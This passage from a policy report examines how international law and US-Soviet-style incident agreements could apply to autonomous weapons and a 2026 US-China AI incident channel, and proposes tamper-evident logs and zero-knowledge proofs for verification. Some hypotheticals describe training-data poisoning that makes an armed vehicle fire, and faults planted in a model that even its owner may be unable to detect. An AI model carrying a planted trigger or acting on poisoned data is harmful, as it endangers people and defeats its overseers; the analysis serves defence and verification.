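A published legal hypothetical applies the question to AI. State A deploys armed autonomous underwater vehicles that remain at sea indefinitely and fire missiles when they detect an actual or imminent attack. State A has tested them during development and again in realistic conditions. Two warships from State B cross State A's territorial sea in *innocent passage*, the peaceful transit that the law of the sea permits. The vehicles malfunction, wrongly classify the ships as attackers and sink both.

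Whether State A has broken the ban on force depends on how much care the law demands of it:

| Standard | What would excuse State A | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Nothing, because no attack was under way | A breach |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | Good training data, thorough tests and a proper legal review of the weapon | Perhaps no breach |
| Abundance of caution | All of these, plus very high confidence in the system, attempts by friendly hackers to break it, and trials against other AI systems | Probably a breach, since such checks should have caught the fault |

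The middle standard has the most support. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it mistakenly believed an attack was occurring. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several others seemed to agree. But the captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide, whereas State A had years to test its vehicles, so a vehicle's hasty judgment is harder to excuse.

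In the hypothetical, State A bears the burden of proof, which seems right because State A has the evidence. To meet that burden, State A would have to show State B how it trained and tested the vehicles, which most navies would be unwilling to do.

The BrahMos launch raises a different legal problem, because nobody in India thought an attack was under way. If India's account is true, nobody decided to use force, so by the reasoning Just Security applied to stray drones, the launch would normally not count as an unlawful use of force. The missile would still have violated Pakistan's airspace.

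Force majeure, which China invoked over the balloon, would rarely excuse an AI accident. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state cannot rely on it if its own conduct contributed to the situation or it had accepted the risk. A state that launches a balloon with limited steering has arguably accepted the risk of wind. In a variation of the hypothetical, two states' underwater vehicles meet, and sonar leads to jamming, warning shots and finally missiles. This escalation might have counted as unforeseeable in 2015, but many navies now use such vehicles, so the better view is that both states should have expected it and tested for it.

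### Self-defense and reparation

State B's right to strike back is a separate question, and the International Court of Justice has treated intent as relevant to it. In the 2003 Oil Platforms case between Iran and the United States, the court noted that nobody had shown that a mine that damaged a US-flagged ship was laid to harm that ship or other American vessels. The judgment does not rule out that an accident can be an armed attack, but it makes that harder for a victim to argue.

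Even after an armed attack, force in self-defense must be necessary. If the vehicles have stopped firing and State A has switched them off, State B has no attack left to repel, and a strike on State A's ports would be punishment rather than self-defense. If the vehicles are still at sea and armed, State B has a much stronger case for destroying them, whatever State A intended. Shutting the system down quickly therefore gives State A legal as well as practical protection.

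The rule that excuses honest mistakes could also excuse State B. The sinking of two warships would look like the start of a war to the captain of a third, who might reasonably fire back. Both states could then have used force under an honest and reasonable mistake, and each could claim to have acted lawfully. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, “war”* that interactions between autonomous vehicles could lead to unintended escalation in this way. Apart from the duty to take care beforehand, the law offers little protection against such escalation.

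In a third version of the hypothetical, State B induces the failure by poisoning the data on which State A trains its vehicles, and they fire on a cruise ship and a naval base belonging to State C. If State C believes that State A was a victim too, it should conclude that striking back is unnecessary. State A would have to contact State C immediately and might need to share forensic data on the poisoning. State B bears more of the responsibility if it could foresee that the vehicles would launch missiles. State A may still be at fault if reasonable security or testing would have caught the tampering.

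The laws of war also require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch argues that the reported findings on Minab therefore show a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", even if nobody meant to hit a school. A serious violation is a war crime if the person responsible acted deliberately or recklessly, and recklessness would not require that anyone knew the building was a school. Keaten (2026), in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

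A state that breaks international law owes full reparation, which can include rebuilding what it destroyed, paying compensation and apologizing. Lawyers disagree about whether State A would still owe compensation for the two ships if its mistake was reasonable and it broke no rule. States have often paid while leaving the legal question open. The United States did so after Belgrade, and again in 1996, when it agreed, without accepting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655. As part of that settlement, eight years after the shootdown, Iran dropped its case at the International Court of Justice. Neither government had changed its account of what the crew of the Vincennes had intended.

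## The US-Soviet accident agreements and plans to extend them to autonomous systems

The settlement over Flight 655 came years after the harm was done. In their agreements of 1971 and 1972, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union decided in advance how their forces would behave near each other and what each side would tell the other when something went wrong. Several current proposals on autonomous weapons are modeled on these agreements.

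### Notice of a nuclear incident

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each side decides for itself which measures are necessary, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, so this promise doesn't commit either to much.

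The duties to give notice are more specific. Each side must immediately tell the other about any of these events if it could create a risk of nuclear war:

- an accidental, unauthorized or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation;
- unidentified objects that its missile-warning systems detect;
- signs of interference with those systems or their communications.

The word "unexplained" means that a government must give notice even if it doesn't yet know whether a fault, a saboteur or a disobedient officer was responsible. A government that waits until it knows the cause may say nothing for days, as India did after its missile landed in Pakistan. The agreement also requires the state whose weapon is involved to try to make it harmless or destroy it, which helps the other side whatever the owner intended.

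The duty to report interference is unusual because it requires a state to notify the rival it may suspect. An innocent rival can then deny involvement before suspicion grows, while a guilty one learns that the other state has noticed the interference.

The agreement's threshold is so high that the patrol boat's missile and the drones over Poland would probably not meet it. The agreement also does not provide for inspections, so a government could hide an accident and hope the other side never found out.

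### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped each other, and both navies' ships and aircraft maneuvered threateningly at close range. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in only two nine-day sessions and avoided political publicity. The US Navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

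A summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the main rules. Ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance from any ship they are shadowing. Crews must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or shine lights at their bridges. Aircraft commanders must use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. Ships use the international code and some special signals, including one for oceanographic work, to show what they are doing, so that an odd course doesn't look hostile. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

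After an incident, the navies exchange information through the naval attachés in each other's capitals. They also meet every year to review how the agreement is working. In 1973 the two governments added a protocol that forbids simulated attacks on nonmilitary ships.

### Judging conduct instead of intent

A captain who cuts across another ship's bow breaks the rules, whether out of aggression or carelessness. Both crews can record the maneuver, even though only one side knows what its captain was thinking. Officers can therefore complain about it and ask the other navy to stop without accusing anyone of planning an attack. Intent still matters a little, because whether an act counts as a simulated attack depends partly on what the crew means by it. The agreement therefore forbids visible acts, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship.

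Rules like these can also make intent easier to judge. Suppose that a navy experiences 100 close approaches, 5 of them hostile. Without agreed rules, it may have no way to tell which. Suppose also that hostile captains break the agreed rules 60% of the time and peaceful captains 2% of the time. A captain who breaks the rules then has about a 61% chance of being hostile, compared with about 2% for one who keeps them. Compliance is therefore reassuring, and a breach is a reason to ask questions, though not proof of hostility.

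The two governments applied the same approach to electronic interference in the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989), printed in the United Nations Treaty Series. If one side's forces are near the other's and detect dangerous interference with their command and control networks, they may inform the forces they believe are responsible. If those forces find that they are causing it, they must quickly stop. Neither side has to admit to causing it on purpose. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) notes that parallel agreements between other states use nearly the same wording.

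The 1989 agreement also covers forces that enter the other side's territory unintentionally or because of force majeure. Those that enter because of force majeure must keep trying to make contact and must take the other side's instructions into account. In return, the other side must care for them, protect their equipment and help repair it. A government whose weapon strays can thus support its claim of accident by following this procedure, although a spy could follow it too.

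These provisions would help only partly with the induced failures described earlier. "Interference" means hampering the signals that control people and equipment. This definition clearly covers jamming a drone's control link, less clearly covers a false GPS signal, and would be hard to stretch to data poisoned years earlier and far away. The agreement also applies only in peacetime, and Russia would not stop jamming Ukrainian drones near its oil ports at Estonia's request.

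### Did incidents become less common?

John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that such incidents had become much rarer than before and around the time of the agreement, according to FAS. A 1985 study by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, cited in the Center for a New American Security's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them.

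Lehman had a reason to praise an agreement that his own navy had negotiated, and the agreement may not have caused the fall in incidents. Relations between the two countries improved in the early 1970s, so captains might have behaved better anyway. But relations were poor again by 1985, when Lehman said that incidents were still well down. Governments also tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, which are likely to be followed by some improvement even without an agreement. The Soviet navy had only recently begun to operate regularly far from home, and might have had fewer incidents as it gained experience. But it was also growing, which probably meant more encounters and makes a fall in incidents more impressive.

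Other navies evidently saw some value in the agreement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements that eleven other NATO members made with the Soviet Union or Russia, beginning with Britain in 1986.

The United States and China also agreed on maritime consultations in 1998 and on rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued. Written rules alone therefore do not explain the success of the US-Soviet agreements. The US and Soviet navies probably also wanted fewer collisions.

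CNAS cites Soviet ships' "shouldering" of American ships in the 1980s as a violation of such measures. In the best-known case, in February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea near Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The 1972 agreement covers only the high seas. The two countries disagreed about whether the American ships could be there at all, which rules on safe maneuvering could not settle. China and the United States have much the same dispute over parts of the South China Sea.

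Rules may limit harm even when relations collapse. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs. The clashes were deadly, but CNAS thinks more soldiers might have died without the agreements.

### A drone outside the rules

On March 14, 2023, Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. The Reaper was remotely piloted, and AI played no known part in the incident. The Russian pilots dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it. One fighter struck the drone, which crashed in international waters. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) argues that the pilots' behavior would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement defines an aircraft as a "manned" craft, and its definition of a warship also requires a crew.

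The incident shows why a rule of conduct would have been useful. Russia denied its fighter had touched the drone. American officials said the harassment was deliberate but that they didn't know whether the collision was. Video from the drone showed the fuel dumping, so a rule against it would have let the United States prove a breach without proving that the pilot meant to hit the drone.

It probably would not have saved the drone, because the pilots' harassment was deliberate. CNAS doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented the collision. Later that year, Russian pilots also harassed Reapers over Syria. Because those incidents happened over land, the 1972 agreement would not have protected even a crewed aircraft.

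The simplest fix would be to change the definition. The 1989 agreement already covers "any military aircraft", without mentioning a crew. But it does not generally forbid dangerous flying, and many of its procedures assume that people on the scene can talk by radio.

Shugart finds similar gaps in the US-China rules. The 2014 memorandum seems to exclude uncrewed warships, and it includes a warning against shining lasers at people but no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls. It also says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without permission. In 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. China said it had only removed a possible hazard to shipping. A clear rule about uncrewed craft would have made that excuse harder to use.

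### The proposed rules

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They modeled it on the 1972 agreement and on the old law of prize, which governed how warships and privateers treated other ships in wartime. Captains at sea could not ask their governments for orders, so governments agreed on rules for them to follow. An autonomous vessel that has lost its radio link is similarly cut off from orders.

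Their central argument is that a rival can see what an autonomous system does but not its code. A rule about behavior can therefore be checked without access to the software. Lack of such access was the main obstacle for foreign investigators in the data-poisoning case.

The table combines the main rules from the 2021 paper, the 2024 report and Shugart's article. The other two columns assess how well a rival could check compliance, based partly on the 2024 report's list of what states can verify.

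| Proposed rule for uncrewed craft | What a rival could observe | What would remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow adapted versions of the existing collision rules | Course, speed and distance | Whether software or a remote operator is steering |
| Fire only if fired on | Who fired first, if sensors recorded it | What the software would do in another situation |
| Show the degree of autonomy by paint, lights or radio | The marking | Whether it is accurate |
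| Stay out of agreed areas, or enter only unarmed | Position, and sometimes weapons | Whether small or hidden craft are there |
| Keep a working radio frequency for crewed ships to use | Whether anyone answers | Who or what is answering |
| Don't blind the other side's sensors or jam its links | The interference | Often, where it comes from |
| Announce when a craft is out of control | The announcement and its timing | Whether the craft really is out of control |
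| Carry no nuclear weapons | Very little | Whether a craft carries one |

The patrol boat in the example fired first, so its owner would have broken the second rule whether the cause was a software fault, a local commander's decision, spoofing or an order from senior leaders. The frigate's government could demand that the owner withdraw similar boats without first proving the cause, but it would still have to judge intent before deciding whether to retaliate.

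CNAS's 2021 paper favors rules that states would follow out of self-interest. If every autonomous craft fires only when fired on, and everyone knows this, states have a reason not to attack one and no need to fire first. A government could announce such a policy on its own.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. A state might benefit from marking a system falsely, and even a system's own operators have sometimes misunderstood how autonomous it was. Governments would find it hardest to agree on exclusion zones in disputed waters, where the zones are most needed, because keeping craft out could look like giving up a claim. Rules can also fail when following them makes a new weapon much less effective. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow prize law, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

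Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, focuses more on what happens after an accident. Kahn argues that states have no established protocol for an accident involving an autonomous system, and proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would guide the parties and offer them ways out of a conflict neither wants. Such an agreement would suit cases like the BrahMos launch, which rules of the road could not have prevented.

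Horowitz renewed the proposal in 2026, suggesting a forum where states share information about their deployment of military systems that use machine learning. The forum could build on the existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

Few people had worked out the details when these proposals appeared. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. At the end of one workshop, a participant guessed that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than on all previous days combined.

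### Testing the rules in a crisis

CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, tried out possible rules in a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which experts play through an imagined crisis. The exercise, described in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, was set in the South China Sea about six years in the future. In the scenario, the United States sent an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both powers deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft.

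The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then ignored them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that American craft would then at least not add to the confusion, and that a public declaration would put pressure on China. Shugart also said the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. But if so, the declaration would barely change American behavior, and its main value would be that China would know what to expect.

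The measures might fail in a full crisis. Shugart explains that governments may then want to use uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. Shooting down a drone shows resolve without killing anyone, and the owner can more easily choose not to retaliate than if a pilot had died. A government might therefore drop a rule that protects drones because attacking one seems safer than the alternatives.

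If that reasoning is right, the failure of the rules would make accidents harder to recognize without necessarily making war more likely. When both sides are using drones to send deliberate signals, a drone that rams a ship because of a software fault will look like another signal. CNAS also warns that in a crisis a government might treat a violation as grounds for escalating, so an accidental violation could do more harm than the same accident would if there were no rule.

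The 2024 report's more comprehensive set of measures would let either side exempt uncrewed systems from any rule except the ban on carrying nuclear weapons, at any time and for as long as necessary. An announced exemption is better than a secret breach, because the other side knows that it can no longer rely on the rules. But an announcement during a crisis could itself look like preparation for an attack.

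An exercise is weak evidence about a real crisis, since the players risk nothing and different experts might choose differently. In a separate exercise on AI in nuclear command, the players had more confidence in human sources of decision support than in machine sources, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024). They were judging tools that advised them, not messages from a rival's boat. But a frigate's captain may likewise find an automatic broadcast that a boat is out of control less convincing than a call from an officer, which will usually come later.

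### How far the comparison with crewed ships holds

The 1972 agreement relied on commanders. A navy could identify the captain of a ship that had broken the rules, ask for an explanation, and punish or retrain that captain. An uncrewed boat has no captain, and its remote operators may have been responsible for many boats at once. Horowitz and Scharre respond that the rules apply to outward behavior, which an observer can judge the same way whether a person or software is steering. This works for deciding that a boat broke a rule, but the annual review would lack a captain's account of what happened. Software is in one respect easier to correct than captains, because a single update can fix every boat in a fleet, but the other navy can't see the update and would have to wait for evidence of better behavior.

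A software update can also make that evidence out of date. If a type of boat has kept the rules in each of 300 independent encounters, an observer can be 95% confident that it breaks them in fewer than about 1% of such encounters. If the owner then replaces the software and the new version has kept the rules in each of six encounters, the observer can be 95% confident only that the breach rate is below about 39%. The earlier record is still useful evidence if the update was small, but only the owner knows how small it was. Navies replace captains too, but not all at once, whereas an update can change every boat of that type in the same way at the same time.

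Much of the 1972 agreement also depends on seamanship. It calls for "caution" and a safe distance, and it assigned a committee to study whether fixed distances were practical, but the navies never agreed on any. A programmer has to define a safe distance as a number, and the two sides may choose different numbers, such as the 500 meters and one kilometer in the patrol boat example. An agreement for autonomous craft would probably need to specify fixed distances.

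Spoofing creates a different problem, because a spoofed boat may enter a forbidden area even though its software follows every rule. The CNAS report proposes that neither side blind the other's navigation sensors or interfere with its control systems. This would cover spoofing by either side, but not by a third country that wants them to quarrel. The more often faults and spoofing make innocent craft break the rules, the weaker a breach is as evidence of hostile intent. In the earlier example of 100 approaches, if innocent craft broke the rules 10% of the time instead of 2%, the probability that a rule-breaker was hostile would fall from 61% to 24%. A boat that kept the rules would be about as likely to be innocent as before.

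Underwater craft are the hardest to include, because rules of conduct work only when someone can see whether they are followed. The 1972 agreement dealt mainly with ships and aircraft, and American and Russian submarines collided under water in 1992 and 1993. Some of CNAS's proposals, such as the ban on nuclear weapons, cover undersea vehicles, but CNAS notes that small or stealthy craft may be easy to hide.

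Rivals are also more tempted to harass uncrewed craft, because nobody aboard can be killed. A rival may even provoke one to learn how its software or remote operators react, which the 2024 report calls collecting "stimulative intelligence." A policy of firing only when fired on would not stop a ship from nudging the craft, dropping a net on it or dumping fuel in its path. Shugart partly accepts this problem, because more harassment with fewer deaths may be a tolerable exchange and could give governments a way to back down. That is less reassuring if the craft is armed and its software may mistake harassment for an attack.

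The largest difference may be in what the two rivals want. According to Shugart, Chinese officials deliberately raise the perception of risk to discourage American military operations near China. If so, rules that make encounters safer would reduce a risk that China finds useful. Chinese officials also seem to regard military communication links as a reward for better American behavior, and China tends to see trust as a precondition for verification rather than a result of it. Some Chinese officers see it differently. In a 2020 article, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the People's Liberation Army argued for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and gave the 1972 agreement as an example.

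## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The US-Soviet agreements specified which incidents each side had to report. The United States and China have promised each other a channel for AI incidents, but have published almost nothing about how it will work.

The United States and China made their first joint commitment on military AI on November 16, 2024, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima. The two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement has no inspections or penalties attached. It covers only that one decision, so it would not restrict the use of AI on an armed patrol boat or in software that advises a president on whether a nuclear attack has begun. Lora Saalman of SIPRI considers it an important point of agreement, according to AsiaOne, although both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear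 and related systems.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

The channel grew out of trade talks. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a mechanism there for reporting AI incidents that affect national security (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

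After the summit, each government published its own account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has nearly the same wording, but refers to AI and puts the next exchange "in November 2026." The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the two governments probably mean the same thing. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's account does not use it.

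China also announced that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. It is unclear whether the memorandum will cover autonomous weapons or whether the two sides have signed it yet.

### What happened in November

On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

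It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19, so officials may count that conversation as the exchange. If so, the working-level questions are probably still open, because presidents rarely use a summit to settle details such as who will answer calls.

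The most concrete result from Shenzhen is a reported promise to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the promise once as covering "any military decisions that SI makes" and once as meaning that AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions." The difference matters because firing a single missile from a patrol boat is a military decision but may not be a major action.

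The promise could make a false claim of accident more damaging to the government that makes it. If a government has promised to keep people in control and then blames its software for an attack, it admits that it did not keep the promise. But an attack can be a mistake even if a person approved it. An operator who has five seconds to approve a target may trust a mistaken classification, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, observes that in many systems nominally under human control, the person gives only formal approval.

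### What remains unknown about the channel

EconoTimes and Berkowitz both note that the governments have not defined a reportable incident. The public also does not know who will staff the channel, what a notice must contain or how the other side should respond. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. If that is its full scope, neither government would have to report interference with its systems, a duty the United States and the Soviet Union accepted for their missile warning systems. For example, a navy that found poisoned images in the training data for an armed boat would not have to report them before the boat fired.

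Whether the channel covers weapons is also uncertain. The treasury and commerce officials who negotiated it would be natural contacts for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. The planned military memorandum seems better suited to incidents such as a drone straying or a boat firing. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network, the incident would fall under both arrangements, and each group of officials might assume the other was handling it. The governments could avoid this by requiring whichever group receives a notice to pass it to the other at once.

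Lonergan points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification, so they are not arms control. They are better seen as confidence-building measures. A government that concealed an incident would break a political promise, but the other side would have no agreed way to find out.

### Proposals from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Two weeks before the September summit, two participants in the dialogue published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

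Melanie Sisson's rule, described earlier, would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes similar limits, including protection for energy, finance and health care. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two militaries cannot use the same phrase for very different degrees of autonomy.

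Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggests a stricter rule in a reply to Sisson's earlier paper on AI crises. He proposes that neither country use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command at all. This rule would be easier to apply after an incident. If China found an American AI agent disrupting its nuclear command network, the United States would have broken Kahl's rule whoever had approved the operation. Under Sisson's rule, China would first have to find out whether a person had authorized it, and only the United States would know. Even under Kahl's rule, spies who enter such a network to read messages may look just like attackers preparing to disable it.

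Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. As the Hugging Face case showed, "still under investigation" is the safest first answer, because officials may not know the cause yet.

The two sides need a common vocabulary to make such messages quick and clear. Kahl proposes a joint taxonomy of failures and incidents, and standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects. A taxonomy based on causes would be hard to use at first, because the cause may still be under investigation. One based on visible effects would work better, because a duty officer could report "uncrewed surface craft, unintended missile launch, more launches possible" without knowing whether a bug or spoofing had caused the launch.

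Kahl also proposes that the two sides agree on ways to verify text and voice messages, and promise not to imitate each other's officials with AI. Without verification, a third country that wanted a war could clone an admiral's voice to confess to an attack, or send a reassuring message while another strike was on its way.

The *double-distinguishability problem*, as Kahl calls it, makes all of this harder to monitor. Civilian and military networks are likely to contain much of the same AI software, such as tools for hacking, so an inspector cannot easily tell a weapon from a commercial product. It is also difficult to tell which military drones carry AI at all. In most arms control agreements, the parties could at least count missiles or tanks.

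If incidents must be reported through the channel only when they involve AI, the government that owns the system is the only one that can tell whether an incident qualifies. It could avoid reporting by saying that a person was steering, and the reports it did make would reveal to its rival which of its weapons use AI. The governments could largely avoid both problems by requiring reports of all incidents involving uncrewed craft and all unexplained intrusions, whatever software was involved.

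### What it would take to prove a malfunction

As mentioned in the first section, Sun proposes technical means of telling failures from attacks, but does not specify them. The table applies four possibilities, drawn from existing methods of protecting and inspecting records, to the patrol boat.

| Evidence | What it could show | How a guilty owner could fake it | What it would expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
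| Tamper-evident log | Whether the software or an operator gave the launch command, and that nobody has edited the record since | Feed the boat false sensor data, so that the log accurately records a staged mistake | Sensor range, reaction time and tactics |
| Orders and software sealed in advance | That the orders and program existed before the incident | Seal harmless orders and give the real ones by voice | Rules for opening fire, and perhaps the model itself |
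| Mathematical proof about hidden data | That the sealed software would have fired on the sealed sensor readings | Seal software with a planted fault, or false readings | Very little |
| Joint or third-party inspection | Whether the hardware, records and witnesses agree | Replace parts, coach witnesses or delay access | Potentially everything about the boat |

A tamper-evident log relies on the cryptographic fingerprints described in the section on data poisoning. Each time the boat adds an entry, it computes a new fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

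*new fingerprint = hash of (previous fingerprint + new entry)*

The hash function produces each fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same fingerprint. If the owner later changes the entry for 2:14 a.m., every fingerprint after 2:14 will be different. A rival that holds a later fingerprint would notice the change as soon as it saw the log.

The rival must therefore receive fingerprints of the record while the boat is at sea. If the boat sends one every minute, its owner can rewrite at most the last minute of the record. But radio transmissions can reveal the boat's position. If the boat keeps radio silence and deposits its fingerprints in port, its owner can rewrite the record of the whole patrol before then, unless the boat carries recording hardware that the owner cannot alter. Neither country would readily trust such hardware from the other.

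The fingerprints reveal almost nothing, as long as the boat mixes a secret random number into each entry. Without that number, a rival could guess likely entries, such as "weapon armed", and check them against the fingerprints. If the owner arranges the fingerprints as a branching tree rather than a chain, it can prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million by revealing that entry and about 20 fingerprints. The owner could then open ten minutes of the log and keep the rest of the patrol secret. The rival may suspect, with some justification, that the owner is withholding the incriminating part.

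Sealing records in advance works in a similar way. Before each patrol, the owner deposits a fingerprint of the boat's software and orders. If the boat fires, the owner opens the orders and shows that it had told the boat to keep a kilometer away from the frigate and not to shoot first. The two sides would have to limit each boat to one numbered deposit per patrol. Otherwise the owner could seal 50 different sets of orders and open whichever suited the incident. The owner would also have to prove that the boat was running the sealed software. The usual proof is a signed statement from a chip on board, but the owner's own engineers may have installed that chip.

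Disclosing the boat's orders gives a rival useful information. Once the frigate's navy knows that the boat tolerates any approach that stays at least 200 meters away, its captains can harass other boats of the same type from 210 meters.

The third possibility, a *zero-knowledge proof*, would avoid much of this exposure. It lets someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. The owner could prove that the sealed software, given the sealed sensor readings, classified the frigate as an attacker and fired, without showing the rival either the software or the readings. Daniel Kang and colleagues demonstrated such proofs for a realistically large image classifier in 2022. The rival would still not learn from the proof why the software made the mistake. Even someone with full access to a model may be unable to tell whether its trainer planted the fault, as the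 cryptographic results on backdoors showed.

Inspection provides the richest evidence because inspectors can follow up on surprises, such as a cut seal, an operator whose account doesn't match the log, or a second radio that no document mentions. But they would need to see things that navies keep even from their allies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial answer in *managed access*. When inspectors visit a suspect site, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let the inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random. For the patrol boat, the host could cover the radar but let inspectors copy the launch circuit's memory. Managed access is easier with chemicals than with AI. An inspector can test a sample for nerve agent without learning how the rest of the factory works, whereas the evidence about a model's mistake may lie in the same weights that make it useful.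 No member of the convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, which suggests governments hesitate to use even carefully designed rights of access.

### When proof is itself dangerous

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this conflict between proof and secrecy is the main obstacle to limiting arms. A rival needs enough access to be confident that the other side is complying. But the same access may show where the other side's weapons are and how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if

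*the least access that reassures the rival ≤ the most access the owner can safely allow*

If the first amount is larger, the two states may keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's government obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, which other governments took as evidence of hidden weapons. But Saddam Hussein had another reason to keep inspectors out. They visited the security organizations that protected his regime. American and British aircraft bombed some of those organizations in December 1998, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to spy on them. A state that refuses access can therefore be guilty, afraid for its security, or both.

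Coe and Vaynman wrote about limits on weapons. Proving that an incident was an accident can require much narrower access than verifying those limits, since the rival needs to understand one incident rather than count an arsenal year after year. But every patrol boat of the same type may run the same model, so American experts who study one Chinese boat to find out why it fired may learn how to cause errors in all of them. A captured tank also reveals something about other tanks, but with a copy of a model, an attacker can try millions of inputs in simulation until one causes an error.

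China could reduce this danger by retraining the model before showing the Americans its records, so that they learned only about software no longer in use. It would have to keep an exact copy of the old version to preserve the evidence. Retraining also takes time, and weaknesses often survive it, especially if the new model is trained on the same images.

Inspectors from a neutral country could examine everything and report only their conclusion. Both governments would have to trust them, and both countries' intelligence services would have good reason to recruit them. If the inspectors concluded the incident was an accident but could not explain why, a suspicious government would be in much the same position as before.

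For these reasons, full proof seems unlikely in the cases where it would matter most. Fingerprints deposited in advance are the best place to start. They reveal little until someone opens the logs, and they prevent the owner from rewriting its records after an incident. However, their value depends on routine use before anything goes wrong. If a navy first produces a sealed log on the day its boat hits a frigate, it will look as if it had prepared for the collision. Sealing the log of every patrol gives it some credibility, even if it opens only one.

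### What Chinese officials say

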